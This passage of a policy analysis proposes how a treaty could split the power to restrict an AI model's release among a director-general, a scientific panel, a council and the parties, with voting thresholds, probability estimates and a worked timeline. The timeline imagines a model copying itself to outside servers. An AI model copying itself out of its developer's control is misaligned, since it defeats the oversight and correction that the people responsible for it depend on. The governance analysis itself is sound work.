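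An expiry date also affects what people do before it arrives. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to end can use the time to prepare for a burst of activity, and that lobbyists can concentrate on the renewal vote. He is discussing agreements that last for years, but a company under a thirty-day order could also have its model ready to release the morning after the order ends. The order should therefore state what would end it early, so that the company has a reason to spend the time fixing the model. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Such conditions should be easier to write for one model than for a treaty.

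The drafts' evidence standard, that inaction poses a security risk, is too loose to test. Requiring the director-general to show that catastrophe is more likely than not would be stricter, but it would prevent justified restrictions. In the earlier example, where a restriction could avoid 400 units of harm and would itself cause 4, a 1 per cent chance of danger was enough. The treaty could instead require strong evidence of what the model did and allow uncertainty about what might follow. The director-general would have to show, for example, that the model copied itself to an outside server, but not that a disaster would result.

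Published reasons would let other governments and developers check whether the director-general treated similar models alike. The developer should receive more detail than the public, since some details could help others reproduce the capability.

Neither draft gives the developer a hearing. The dispute procedures are for states, which must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain themselves within five days. A treaty could give companies a hearing on the same schedule, after the order had taken effect. Three reviewers, independent of the director-general and the council, could then narrow or cancel an order that lacked evidence or went beyond the treaty. They should leave governments to decide whether the danger justified the restriction.

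Scher and colleagues argue that requiring council consensus protects their agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. The requirement does this, but it also makes it hard to keep an emergency reduction in force after thirty days. A treaty could let a majority tighten a limit and require a larger majority to loosen a permanent one. Provisional restrictions should be easier to lift than permanent ones because they rest on early evidence that may be wrong.

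Leaving the treaty must also take longer than waiting for an order to end. Both drafts require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four months for an agreement of this type, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre. Four months would prevent a government from escaping a 30-day order by withdrawing, but only barely if members can extend the order by another 90 days.

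### One way to divide the power

The design below gives each of the four candidates a different job.

| Decision | Who makes it | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose a restriction for 30 days | Director-general | None | No restriction begins |
| Confirm that the model did what the order describes | Scientific panel | 7 days after the order | The restriction ends |
| Cancel the restriction early | Executive council, by majority | 30 days after the order | The restriction continues |
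| Extend it by up to 90 days | Qualified group of parties | 30 days after the order | The restriction ends |
| Adopt a permanent rule | Special meeting of all parties | Before the extension ends | The restriction ends |

The panel would have its own testers. If the developer refused to let them examine the model, the seven-day deadline would pause until it allowed the examination. The council would have 15 members, but neither the developer's home state nor any state that had asked for the restriction could vote. Extending a restriction would require two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of the states in a five-member developer camp. The director-general could lift a restriction at any time on the panel's advice.

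This power would cover the release of a finished model, unlike the one in MIRI's drafts. Each member would need a domestic law that put the director-general's order into effect within a day. No government could veto the order during the first thirty days, although the home state could ask the council to cancel it.

Dividing the power helps most by letting the panel check the official's decisions. Suppose that, in the earlier model of speed and accuracy, the panel reports seven days after the fast official acts. It would then end two-thirds of the official's mistaken restrictions and one in 20 of the justified ones. A restriction that ends after seven days costs 7/30 as much as one that lasts the full 30 days.

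| Harm avoidable (H) | Official alone | Official, then panel | Council acting on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.57 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 2.04 | 2.43 | 2.06 |

With the panel's help, the official does better than alone at every level of harm, and better than a fairly quick council when the harm is large. This result depends on whether the panel can identify mistakes within a week. If the panel ended no restrictions, the benefit would be the same as for the official alone.

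The later votes provide consent, but they also give opponents more chances to defeat a restriction. Suppose the panel supports a justified restriction 95 per cent of the time, and each of the 13 voting council members has a 30 per cent chance of voting to cancel it. The restriction then survives the council 94 per cent of the time. If the group of parties confirms it 80 per cent of the time, the chance that it lasts beyond thirty days is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.80, or about 71 per cent. A company could defeat the restriction by persuading any one of the three bodies. Each body could also blame another for a bad outcome.

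### The self-copying model, day by day

The case below shows how this design would handle the self-copying model, which the developer plans to release on day 21. The votes and test results are invented.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer reports that the model copied itself to outside servers |
| 2 | The director-general bans its release for 30 days and publishes reasons |
| 3 | The home government puts the order into effect |
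| 7 | The developer has its hearing |
| 9 | The panel's testers report that the model copied itself in six of 20 tests |
| 11 | Four of 13 council members vote to cancel the order; seven were needed |
| 18 | Independent reviewers narrow the order after an appeal |
| 21 | The planned release date passes |
| 29 | The parties extend the restriction by 84 votes to 36, with three of the five developer states in favour |
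| 70 | A repaired version passes its tests |
| 72 | The director-general lifts the restriction |

The order names the model and bans the developer from releasing it or giving outsiders access. It also requires the developer to preserve its records and help find the escaped copies. On day 18, the reviewers change the order to let the developer's staff run the model on isolated computers, because the original wording prevented the developer from studying the fault.

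Without an extension, the order would lapse on day 32. The vote on day 29 allows it to last until day 122 at the latest. Because that is still almost three months before the next regular meeting, the design requires a special meeting. In this case the repair makes a longer restriction unnecessary, though the parties might still want a permanent rule on self-copying.

The testers run the repaired model 200 times and see no copying. Another 20 tests would have been weak evidence, because a model that copied itself one time in ten would have a 12 per cent chance of passing all of them. Even with 200 tests, a model that copied itself one time in a hundred would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing all 200. The panel should report that uncertainty when it recommends lifting the order. The developer releases the model 51 days late.

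If the testers had failed to reproduce the copying, the order would have ended on day 9. The developer would still have had 12 days to prepare for its planned release, so the mistake would have done it very little harm. A week's interruption to a product already on sale would have been much more harmful.

If only two developer states had supported the extension, the restriction would have lapsed on day 32 despite the panel's finding. The developer could have released the faulty model 11 days late. Other governments could have kept it out of their own markets, but the treaty would have had no further power over the release.

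The home government could also refuse to enforce the order on day 3. The director-general could not compel it, but the other members would have 18 days to prepare before the release. Even without the home government's help, each member could order the operators of servers in its own territory to preserve the evidence, disconnect the machines and delete the escaped copies.
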